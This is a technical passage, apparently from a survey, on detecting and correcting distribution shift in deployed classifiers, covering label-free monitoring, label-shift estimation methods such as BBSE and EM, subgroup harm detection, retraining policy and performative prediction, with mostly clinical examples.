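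Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on models that predict a range for a number, such as a person's medical spending. After the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to raise an alarm on three datasets, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 537, 603 and 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. When the researchers instead limited the frequency of false alarms, the gap almost disappeared on two of the datasets (102 against 111 cases, and 156 against 154).

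### Monitoring without labels

When labels are late or missing, a team can measure how often the deployed model disagrees with other models that fit the same training data. These models tend to agree on familiar cases and differ on cases where the training data did not determine the answer.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M.

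1. Train the classifier with a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score.
2. Take many batches of held-out cases. For each batch, draw many alternative sets of predictions from the range, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier.
3. After release, do the same with each batch of new cases. Raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is above 90% of the recorded ones.

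For example, if the highest disagreement rate was below 12% in 90% of the held-out batches, a new batch with a highest rate of 18% would set off the alarm. Once the classifier is in use, D3M does not need the training data, which a hospital may have to keep private.

The table shows how often D3M and three other methods detected a harmful shift from 50 unlabelled cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and further training for every batch.

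| Method | Heart patients at other hospitals | New set of everyday photographs | Tumour slides from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |

No method was best everywhere. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs on the heart data, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

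Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. They also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included other ages. As the mixture moved further from the training ages, performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternative methods.

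D3M's guarantees assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and that disagreement rises enough when the classifier gets worse. If a harmful shift does not raise the highest disagreement rate, the chance of detecting it is provably little higher than the false-alarm rate, however many cases the team collects. Suppose some patients in group B have a disease that leaves no trace in their records, which look just like those of healthy patients in A. The classifier and all the alternatives will confidently call these patients healthy, so disagreement will not rise.

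*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, by D3M's lead author and others, for monitoring tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while remaining correct on a small set of labelled old cases. These goals conflict when the new batch resembles the old data, so if the model can easily achieve both, the new batch probably differs from the old data.

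The researchers tested the method on 14 shifts with two foundation models, using batches of 128 cases. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The better version for each dataset flagged at least 99% of batches in six of the seven harmful shifts. It raised no alarm on at least 92% of batches in four of the seven harmless ones. But on diabetes records, where accuracy had risen by 2.3 points, it raised false alarms on at least 92% of batches.

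The choice of foundation model mattered most for shifts between subgroups. On Waterbirds, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points, the version for TabPFN flagged 46% of batches and the version for TabICL flagged 99%. A team would not know in advance which version to trust.

The researchers also prove that no monitor of this kind can track harm perfectly. The change in accuracy depends only on how many cases move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A monitor based on input features also reacts to movements elsewhere, because it has no labels to show where that region is.

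### What no label-free method can detect

If the correct labels change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no method without labels can detect the change. A label-free monitor uses only the inputs and the model's outputs, and the outputs depend only on the inputs. It will therefore raise alarms exactly as often as before, even if every prediction is now wrong.

For example, a hospital may adopt a stricter definition of a disease, which raises the classifier's error rate in group B from 20% to 30% even though the scans and predictions look the same as last year's. A growing hidden group can have the same effect if its members' records look like everyone else's.

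The only protection is a regular sample of cases with true labels, which need not be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in B's error rate at the 5% level, the team needs about 137 labelled cases from B. If B makes up 30% of patients, a random sample of all patients would need about 456 people to include that many. Sampling each group separately and combining the results using the groups' current shares takes fewer labels.

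### Finding the groups that got worse

The change may harm groups that are not on the team's list. SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, uses labelled cases from before and after the change, or from two sites, to search for affected groups. The team first chooses the smallest group and the smallest decline that would matter, such as 5% of cases and a drop of five percentage points in accuracy.

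SHIFT uses part of the data to predict where the classifier's errors have increased, and groups those cases together. It then tests on the remaining data whether performance on that group has declined by more than the tolerance. Using separate data matters because a search through thousands of possible groups will find some that got worse by chance. SHIFT runs one test for declines caused by a change in the inputs and another for those caused by a change in the relationship between inputs and labels.

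If either test finds a decline, the second stage tests whether a change in only one variable, or a few, could explain it, and keeps every explanation that the data cannot rule out. With little data, several wrong explanations may remain, so a person has to check them.

Singh and colleagues tested a readmission-prediction model from an academic hospital on patients at a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT pointed to the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. Retraining would have adapted the model to this data error. After the researchers corrected it instead, SHIFT no longer found a significant decline from changed inputs.

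In another study, the researchers applied a model of public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a group that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Changing the model only for the affected group, using the demographic variables that SHIFT identified, raised the AUROC to 0.748.

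The general update also harmed some people. In one subgroup, its AUROC was 0.418, worse than guessing, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update. The subgroup was small and both figures are uncertain, but they show why a team should compare an update with the old model within each subgroup.

SHIFT can also miss groups. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each of the two datasets being compared, it detected a harmful change in how labels relate to inputs only 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a kernel-based alternative.

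### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Even true labels can mislead if people act on the predictions, as with the loan predictions described earlier. Suppose a model flags 200 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 100 of them would return without further care. A follow-up appointment halves that risk. If doctors give appointments to 180 of these patients, 45 of the 180 return, along with 10 of the other 20. The model's precision appears to fall from 50% to 27.5%, although its predictions were sound and the appointments prevented 45 readmissions.

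Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. They ask how well the model predicts what would happen to a patient given a particular treatment, and compare three remedies.

**Random treatment.** The hospital decides by lottery, with known probabilities, who gets an appointment. It then weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. If flagged patients have an 80% chance of an appointment, about 40 of the 200 will not get one, and about 20 of those 40 will return. Each of the 40 has a weight of five, so the estimated return rate without an appointment is 100 out of 200, the correct 50%. The lottery can favour the treatment that the model recommends, but it still withholds useful care from some patients.

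**Estimated probabilities.** If a lottery is unacceptable, the hospital can estimate from its records how likely each patient was to get an appointment, and use the same weights. Monitoring can't begin until the hospital has collected data for a period after release. The method also assumes that the records contain everything relevant that doctors acted on, which nobody can verify. It works worst when doctors trust the model most. If they give appointments to 99% of flagged patients, only two of the 200 go without, and each counts 100 times.

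To check for over-confidence, the hospital compares the predicted risk under the treatment each patient actually received with what happened, separately for each group. If the model predicts a 25% risk for patients in group B who have appointments, and 35% of them return, it is too optimistic about them. This check needs no weights, so it still works if nearly everyone gets the same treatment. Without a lottery, it too assumes that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the doctors.

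Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of sudden change to compare the remedies. Checking for over-confidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Ignoring the doctors' actions sometimes gave the fastest alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Random treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them, because it left fewer patients in that group.

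An alarm about over-confidence can be hard to interpret, since the model may have been badly calibrated for a small group from the start. The hospital should therefore check calibration in each group before release. Feng and colleagues also note that patients may join or leave a hospital because of the model, which is another source of bias. Weighting by treatment does not correct this bias, so the hospital still needs to count the patients who join and leave in each group.

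## Estimating the new shares and correcting predictions without retraining

When a change in the mix of subpopulations raises a classifier's error rate, the team running it can often correct the predictions without training a new model or waiting for new labels. The team estimates the new shares from unlabelled cases and adjusts each predicted probability to match. Unlike robust training, this correction happens after the mix has changed.

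The simplest case is label shift, where the groups are the labels, as when a disease becomes more common.

### Estimating how common a label has become

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data were ill, and a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. At the training prevalence it flags 18% of all patients. This month it flags 34%. If π is the new prevalence, then

0.34 = 0.90 π + 0.10 (1 − π)

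and so π = (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls the general method black box shift estimation (BBSE) because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The method works for any number of labels.

1. On labelled validation data, measure how often the classifier predicts label i for cases whose true label is j. These fractions form the confusion matrix C.
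2. On the new cases, count how often the classifier predicts each label. Call this list of frequencies m.
3. Solve m = Cq for q, the new frequencies of the true labels.

The method assumes that the inputs within each label have the same distribution as before, that every label in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the matrix is invertible. The matrix is not invertible if the classifier cannot tell two labels apart, but the classifier can otherwise be biased or inaccurate. Epidemiologists were already using a similar correction for screening tests in 1966.

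The share of cases a model flags can be a poor estimate of the true rate, even if the two used to match. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, which is the true rate, and then 5% in January. If the model catches half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of patients without pneumonia, its errors roughly cancel out in the earlier months, but the true rate in January is 9.9%.

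### Correcting a score

Once the team knows the new prevalence, it can correct each patient's predicted probability using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each label by the ratio of that label's new frequency to its old frequency, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Take a patient with a score of 0.40, meaning a 40% chance of being ill at the training prevalence of 10%. At a prevalence of 30%, the calculation is

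- ill: 0.40 × 30/10 = 1.20
- healthy: 0.60 × 70/90 = 0.47
- corrected score: 1.20 / (1.20 + 0.47) = 0.72

With two labels, the correction never changes the order of the patients' scores, so the AUROC stays the same. But it changes which patients are above a fixed cut-off. A corrected score of 0.50 corresponds to an original score of 0.21, so a clinic that flags everyone above 0.50 will now flag many patients it would previously have sent home.

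A fall in prevalence lowers the corrected scores. If the disease drops from 10% of patients to 1%, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.27. Leaving a patient with that score unflagged minimises the expected number of errors, but missing an ill patient may be worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the clinic should flag everyone with a corrected score above 0.10, including this patient.

### Why a weak classifier gives a poor estimate

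The calculation divides by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so it also divides any chance error in the flagged share. The error grows by a factor of 1/0.80 = 1.25 when the rates are 90% and 10%, and by a factor of 1/0.20 = 5 when they are 60% and 40%.

Suppose 30% of patients are ill and the clinic has 1,000 unlabelled cases. The better classifier's estimate will usually fall between 26% and 34%, and the weaker one's between 15% and 45%. The clinic would need nearly 18 times as many cases to get an equally precise estimate from the weaker classifier, even if it knew that classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates exactly.

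Lipton and colleagues prove a general version. The squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old frequencies is, with high probability, at most

(c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + K log m / m)

where n is the number of labelled validation cases, m the number of unlabelled new ones, K the number of labels and c a constant. The vector w contains the true ratios, so a larger shift is harder to measure. The number σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, is zero if the classifier cannot separate some of the labels. Collecting more unlabelled cases reduces only the second term, so a small validation set limits the accuracy however many patients the clinic sees. The researchers suggest building the training set with equal numbers of each label where possible, which keeps the ratios from becoming very large.

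Correcting for a shift that has not happened can make predictions worse. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, and the clinic applies the weaker classifier to only 200 patients. About one time in six, the estimate will be 27% or more by chance, and the correction will then raise a correct score of 0.40 to at least 0.69. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise correcting only after a test has detected a shift.

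Chance can also produce an impossible estimate. If the better classifier flags 8% of a batch, which is below its false-positive rate, the formula gives a prevalence of −2.5%. The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, but the corrected score would then be zero for every patient, however ill, so a small positive minimum is safer.

### The expectation-maximisation alternative

Basic BBSE treats patients with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 alike, because both are flagged. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method in 2002 that uses the scores themselves. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to look for the label frequencies that make the new inputs most likely.

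1. Start with the label frequencies from training.
2. Correct every new case's scores using the current estimate of the frequencies.
3. Average the corrected scores for each label. These averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the first example, suppose the classifier gives every flagged patient a score of 0.50 and every other patient 0.012, which are the right probabilities at a prevalence of 10%. With 34% of patients flagged, EM's estimate rises from 10% to 17.8%, 24.0%, 27.4% and 28.9% over four iterations, then settles at 30%, the same answer as BBSE. A full range of scores would provide more information, so EM's estimate can be more accurate.

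Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that EM cannot get stuck at a suboptimal answer. EM maximises a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the frequencies. This sum is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

However, EM treats the scores as true probabilities, so they have to be calibrated. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and gives flagged patients a score of 0.70 when the correct score is 0.50. EM then estimates prevalence at 16% when it is still 10%, and at 35% when it is 30%. BBSE estimates both correctly because it uses measured error rates.

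Alexandari and colleagues reduce the error by setting the old frequency to the average score on validation data, here 13.6%, instead of the share of patients who were ill. If nothing has changed, EM starts and stays at 13.6%, so the ratio of new to old frequency is 1 and the scores remain as they were. This prevents a false correction but does not fix errors already in the scores.

They also compared ways of calibrating a neural network. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, which makes its predictions more or less confident. It cannot fix a network that predicts one label too often, so a better version also adds a constant for each label. The table shows errors in the estimated frequency ratios after a strong shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers used 2,000 validation images, 2,000 new images, and a version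 of BBSE that averages scores instead of counting predictions.

| Calibration | Squared error, EM | Squared error, BBSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105 | 0.0031 |
| Temperature only | 0.0094 | 0.0031 |
| Temperature and a constant for each label | 0.0004 | 0.0029 |

EM is the worse of the two methods without calibration but much the better one with it. Calibration also improved the corrected predictions. In a test on retinal images, researchers reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 50%. The EM correction raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points with scores calibrated on 500 labelled images, and by 2.0 points with uncalibrated scores.

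*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains the difference between BBSE and the likelihood method, EM. BBSE amounts to a crude kind of calibration, in which every case with the same predicted label gets the same probabilities. Limited to that calibration, EM did about as well as BBSE. With finer calibration, its squared error was between a half and a tenth of BBSE's. EM is therefore the better choice for a team with enough labelled data to calibrate its classifier, and BBSE is the safer choice otherwise.

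### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Both methods normally give a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) treats both the confusion matrix and the new frequencies as uncertain and calculates a range for each. The method also assumes that similar labels, such as car and bus, tend to have similar frequencies and error patterns, which helps when some labels have few examples. On CIFAR-10, the absolute errors in its estimated frequencies added up to 0.025, compared with 0.112 for BBSE.

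The comparison with likelihood methods is less convincing. Kimura lists EM and maximum likelihood separately, with errors of 0.194 and 0.052 on CIFAR-10, although both should reach the same answer from the same scores. On a set with 100 labels, EM's error is 2.10, which is impossible because two sets of frequencies cannot differ by more than 2 in total.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the predicted labels of the new cases the classifier is most certain about. They then go through the other cases from most to least certain, correcting each prediction with the current count and adding the predicted label to that count. With the better calibration from the table and a moderate shift, their method had a squared error of 0.00057 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.00123 for EM. Without calibration, a variant of BBSE did better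 than both.

But a better estimate of the frequencies did not reliably produce better predictions. Under the strongest shifts, Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the scores slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered average recall (the fraction of each label's cases that the classifier finds, averaged over the labels). The correction made the classifier less likely to predict labels that had become rare. Under milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly. Alexandari and colleagues had found a gain of nearly six points on the same photographs under a strong shift, so the benefit seems to vary between classifiers. A team can measure the benefit in advance by resampling its validation data to match the new mix of labels.

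### Correcting for label and group together

Label shift assumes that ill patients look the same as before. If ill people in groups A and B look different and B's share grows, the average ill patient changes and the assumption fails. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, solve this by treating each combination of label and group as its own label. They then only need to assume that the distribution of inputs within each combination stays the same, which is the mixture model from the first section. Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation (TTLSA), has five steps.

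1. Train a classifier to predict the pair of label and group, such as "ill, group B", and calibrate its scores.
2. Count how often each pair occurs in the training data.
3. Estimate each pair's new frequency by running EM on unlabelled new cases.
4. Multiply each pair's score by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and rescale the scores to add up to one.
5. Add up the scores over the groups to get the probability of each label.

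In step 1, the researchers train the classifier as if every pair were equally common, so that it does not rely on spurious correlations. They restore the true frequencies afterwards.

Suppose 10% of group A and 50% of group B have a disease, and the population shifts from 90% A and 10% B to 60% A and 40% B. The table shows the correction for a patient whose group is unrecorded.

| Pair | Old frequency | New frequency | Original score | Corrected score |
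|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 9% | 6% | 10% | 3.3% |
| A, healthy | 81% | 54% | 50% | 16.7% |
| B, ill | 5% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| B, healthy | 5% | 20% | 15% | 30% |

The patient's chance of being ill rises from 35% to about 53%. A patient who clearly belongs to A and has a 20% chance of being ill stays at 20%, because the shares of both of A's pairs have shrunk by the same factor. A correction for the label alone would use only the rise in overall prevalence from 14% to 26%, and would wrongly raise this second patient's score to 35%.

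If the clinic does record each patient's group, it can skip the guessing and estimate the prevalence separately within each group.

### How well the joint correction works

Sun and colleagues first tested the method on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the classifier has to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour and label were strongly correlated in the training data. Across the 21 test sets, the correlation ranged from perfect in one direction to perfect in the other.

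The unadapted classifier's AUROC fell steadily as the test sets moved away from the training mix. Two invariant models, trained to ignore colour, did about equally well on every test set. TTLSA matched the invariant models when colour and label were unrelated, and beat them when the two were correlated, whether positively or negatively. TTLSA came closer to a version that knew the true frequencies when it used batches of 512 unlabelled images than when it used batches of 64.

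They found the same pattern on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. They had selected training images in which sex and diagnosis were strongly correlated. Without calibration, all the methods did worse, and a large gap appeared between TTLSA and the version that used the true frequencies.

Both tests used artificially extreme correlations, and neither included a comparison with a robust model such as group DRO. Sun and colleagues made that comparison on four standard datasets. The average accuracies in the table come from model versions selected for average accuracy on validation data, and the worst-group accuracies come from versions selected for worst-group accuracy.

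| Dataset | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Average, TTLSA | Worst group before adapting | Worst group after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.2% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 95.9% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 84.7% | 51.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.7% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 63.8% |
| CivilComments | 88.0% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 79.3% | 74.9% |

Waterbirds is the only one of the four with a large change in the mix. Its most common pair fell from 73% of the training images to 39% of the test images, and adapting improved accuracy on every group. In CelebA, the mix hardly changed, and blond people, especially blond men, were a minority in both sets. The model had been trained as if all pairs were equally common, so adapting it to these low frequencies made it less likely to predict "blond". This reduced total errors, but accuracy fell from 95.9% to 80.7% on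 blond women and from 84.7% to 51.3% on blond men. A team that cares about worst-group accuracy should therefore compare each group's error rate before and after any correction.

The method also needs group labels for training, though perhaps not many. When Sun and colleagues replaced about 94% of them with another model's predictions, average accuracy fell by less than one point on three datasets and by about five on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy fell more, by 7.5 points on CelebA and 12.6 on CivilComments, though Sun and colleagues describe the loss as small.

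A team without group labels can keep several models with different strengths. In *Confidence-Based Model Selection*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023) cluster similar new inputs and use the most confident model for each cluster. This reduced the average shortfall across groups from the best available performance by 2–5% compared with using only robust models.

### Shares that keep moving

If the mix changes continuously, the team has to keep updating its estimate. The simplest way is to base the estimate on the most recent cases, but the team must decide how many to use. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, its classifier has rates of 90% and 10%, and prevalence is rising by half a percentage point a day from around 30%.

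| Cases used | Typical chance error | Error from old data |
|---|---|---|
| Last day | 5.9 points | 0 points |
| Last 7 days | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Last 30 days | 1.1 points | 7.3 points |

A week is the best of the three here. A month would be better if prevalence changed very slowly.

*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that adjusts the model itself slightly after every batch, still without new labels.

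1. Use BBSE to estimate the current label frequencies from the latest unlabelled batch.
2. Calculate the model's average loss on each label from the stored training data, and weight these losses by the estimated frequencies. This is the formula Σ β_k R_k, with labels as groups.
3. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the weighted loss, and use the new version for the next batch.

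Small steps are too slow when the frequencies change quickly, and large steps make the model react to random fluctuations. Since nobody knows in advance how fast the frequencies will change, Bai and colleagues run several copies of the model with different step sizes and give more weight to the copies that have done well.

Bai and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total extra loss compared with some ideal. Their ideal is the best model for each batch, whereas Wu and colleagues had used the best single fixed model in 2021. The fixed model is a weak standard if prevalence alternates between 10% and 50%, because no fixed model does well at both. Over T batches, the regret of Bai and colleagues' method grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the changes in label frequencies from one batch to the next. The bound on the average extra loss per batch is therefore proportional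 to (V/T)^(1/3), so it halves when the frequencies change an eighth as much per batch. Another version of the method does better when old patterns return, as they might in a service with different users on weekdays and at weekends.

### When the correction makes predictions worse

All these methods assume that the distribution of cases within each label or pair stays the same. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new scanner doubles the false-positive rate from 10% to 20%. The classifier now flags 27% of patients, and BBSE estimates prevalence at 21%. The correction then raises a score of 0.40 to 0.62, even though the scanner has made such scores less reliable. Covariate shift causes a similar error. The mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not, so a calibrated classifier's original scores are still right, and any correction makes them less accurate.

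Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old labelled cases to match the estimated new label frequencies, then using a kernel test to compare them with the new inputs. If a difference remains, something besides the label frequencies has changed. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that only the frequencies changed, because the test can miss small changes, so a sample of new labels is still useful.

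Labels and groups absent from training cause a different problem, because the methods have to assign every new case to a known category. The sepsis alert from the start of the pandemic is a likely example. BBSE would probably have counted the extra alerts as more bacterial sepsis and raised the scores further, even though many of the patients had a disease that was not in the training data.

A label can also be present but so rare that the classifier never predicts it, and the confusion matrix then cannot be inverted. Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting its predictions may solve this. If it doesn't, the team can merge the rare label with a similar one and estimate only their combined share.

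Small batches are a particular problem for TTLSA, because the number of pairs grows with every attribute. To compensate, Sun and colleagues add imaginary cases to the counts in each round of EM. If these follow the training mix, they keep the estimate near the old frequencies until there are enough real cases to outweigh them.

People can also manipulate a batch. Suppose a spam filter has the same rates as the medical classifier, spam made up 10% of its training mail, and it now flags 340 of 1,000 messages. A spammer adds 500 harmless messages that the filter will pass. The flagged share falls from 34% to 23%, and the estimated share of spam falls from 30% to 16%. A message with an original score of 0.40 now gets a corrected score of 0.53 instead of 0.72, so the filter may let it through. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that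 a similar attack works on methods that adjust a network's internal settings to each batch. A few malicious images changed the predictions for other people's images. The filter's operator can limit how many messages from one sender count towards the estimate, and how far the estimate can move in a day.

### Objections to using group membership

TTLSA is designed to let a person's probable group affect the prediction. Two patients with equally suspicious scans can get different scores because the disease is more common in one patient's group. Many doctors would accept this, since they already consider a patient's background when they interpret a test. Using group membership this way is harder to defend in lending, where an applicant could be refused because other members of the same group defaulted, and the law may forbid it.

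Sun and colleagues acknowledge the objection, but reply that people often demand equal treatment because they want a model to work well in populations with a different make-up, and that their method can achieve this. This reply addresses a complaint about accuracy, but not the view that a decision should never depend on someone's group. They accept that there can be valid reasons to avoid group information altogether, and that anyone who uses it should show that doing so benefits people in practice.

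A classifier can use group membership without anyone intending it, even if the records leave the group out. A simple model could predict a patient's sex from features of the CheXpert images with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than the 0.861 for fluid around the lungs. An ordinary classifier will also continue to use the correlations from its training data after they have changed. A company that wants to exclude group membership has to train the classifier to ignore it, for example on data in which label and group are unrelated. In Sun and colleagues' two experiments, models trained this way were more accurate than the unadapted classifier when the mix changed a lot, but less accurate than TTLSA wherever the group carried useful information.

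## Retraining on data the model has helped to shape

Correcting a classifier's scores does not help if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or if the classifier never learned the features that matter for a growing group. Its team then has to retrain it. But the old model was in use when the new training data were collected, and it may have influenced them. Users it served badly may have left, and people may have caused some outcomes by acting on its predictions.

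Whether to retrain, and on which data, depends on what caused the alarm. A recording error calls for a repair rather than retraining. If only the mix of groups has changed, old cases from each group are still valid, and the team can keep and reweight them all. If the definition of a label has changed, the old labels are wrong and the team can use only recent ones. If the model's errors have driven a group away, retraining on the remaining users can make the problem worse, as in the earlier examples.

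### When to retrain: the Toronto study

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested retraining rules on the records of 143,049 patients who stayed on general medicine wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on records up to 2018 and tested it on those from 2019 and 2020. To detect shifts without waiting for labels, they applied a kernel test to the model's outputs.

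| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger the younger the patients |
| Patients of one sex | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | Yes |
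| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic, April 2020 only | Yes |

Some of these shifts worsened the model's performance. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, and by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases after the BNP change alone. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, its AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, fell by 0.26.

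The researchers then replayed the 18 months from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, checking the latest 14 days of data each time. Retraining when the test detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings were

- 60 days of recent data for each update, which allows for outcomes that arrive late;
- an alarm when the p-value fell below .01;
- 1,000 hospital encounters in each test.

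Subasri and colleagues also list updating every 120 days among the best settings, but the fixed intervals they describe range only from 7 to 60 days, so it is unclear how the 120-day interval worked with the trigger. Training for longer on the new data made the model overfit and lose what it had learned from older data (catastrophic forgetting). Using all the new encounters worked better than using only those the model had predicted correctly or had flagged as likely deaths.

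The main result is hard to interpret. The researchers report that triggered updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a locked model that was never updated. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so an absolute gain of 0.44 would mean the locked model scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which they give figures. If the 0.44 is in percentage points, the gain was only 0.0044, which would hardly matter to a hospital. The study is evidence that triggered updating helped, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

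More data did not always help. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Pretraining on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals, which is too close to 0.04 to favor either approach there. But as the amount of community data used for fine-tuning grew, the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals. A hospital group that retrains one shared model on whatever data arrive fastest could therefore make the model worse at sites whose data arrive more slowly.

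Subasri and colleagues warn that other tasks will need different settings. A small group, for example, may need a longer window. At a clinic with 1,000 patients a month, 60 days of data contain about 200 patients from a group that makes up 10% of the total, and perhaps only a handful of them died. A trigger can also miss a shift, so a team might also set a maximum time between reviews.

Because the deployment was simulated on past records, no doctor acted on the model's predictions, so the model caused none of the shifts. In a real deployment, the predictions could affect which patients died, and the next version would be trained on those outcomes.

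### Predictions that change the outcome

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes how a mortality model can make its own predictions come true. If it predicts that a patient has a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

Suppose 100 patients have similar records, and 40 of them would die even with full treatment. The model overestimates their risk, and doctors withdraw treatment from 50 of them, all of whom die. Twenty of the other 50 also die. The records show 70 deaths, so a retrained model will put the risk for such patients at 70%. It will look accurate, and newer data of the same kind will appear to confirm its estimate. The hospital can instead estimate the risk under full treatment, as in the earlier example of follow-up appointments, but only if some similar patients still receive it.

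Predictions can also lead to care that prevents the predicted outcome. In the earlier example, without further care, 50% of flagged patients would have returned to hospital, but only 27.5% did when most of them had appointments. Suppose the hospital retrains on these results and offers appointments only to patients with a predicted risk above 30%. The new model predicts 27.5% for this group, so nobody in it gets an appointment and half return. The next model predicts 50%, so the appointments resume and the cycle repeats.

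*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) gives the example of police who keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate. Feedback loops can reinforce or reduce a model's bias, so a team cannot assume that every loop is harmful.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) put these cases into one framework in *Performative Prediction*. Prediction is performative when deploying a model changes the data it later receives. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of cases after the model is deployed. The performative risk is the average loss of model θ on D(θ).

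A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data it produces, no other model would have a lower loss. Retraining on those data then returns the same model.

For example, suppose a model is a single number θ between 0 and 1. Cases in group B have the value 1, cases in group A have the value 0, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and the case's value. Average-loss training then sets θ to B's share of the data. A higher θ suits B better and attracts more of its members, so that

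B's next share = 0.3 + 0.5θ

If B starts with half the cases, the first model is 0.5. B's share then rises to 0.55, the retrained model is 0.55, and the share rises to 0.575. The gap between the model and the share halves with each retraining, and the model settles at 0.6, which is stable because it produces exactly the share it was trained on, but is not optimal.

| Model | B's share afterwards | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
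|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Optimal, θ = 1 | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The optimal model has a lower average loss because it serves A as badly as possible, which drives many of A's members away. It is optimal only in its average loss over the people who remain. Ordinary retraining would undo this result, because a model trained on an 80% share is 0.8, the next is 0.7, and the sequence returns to 0.6.

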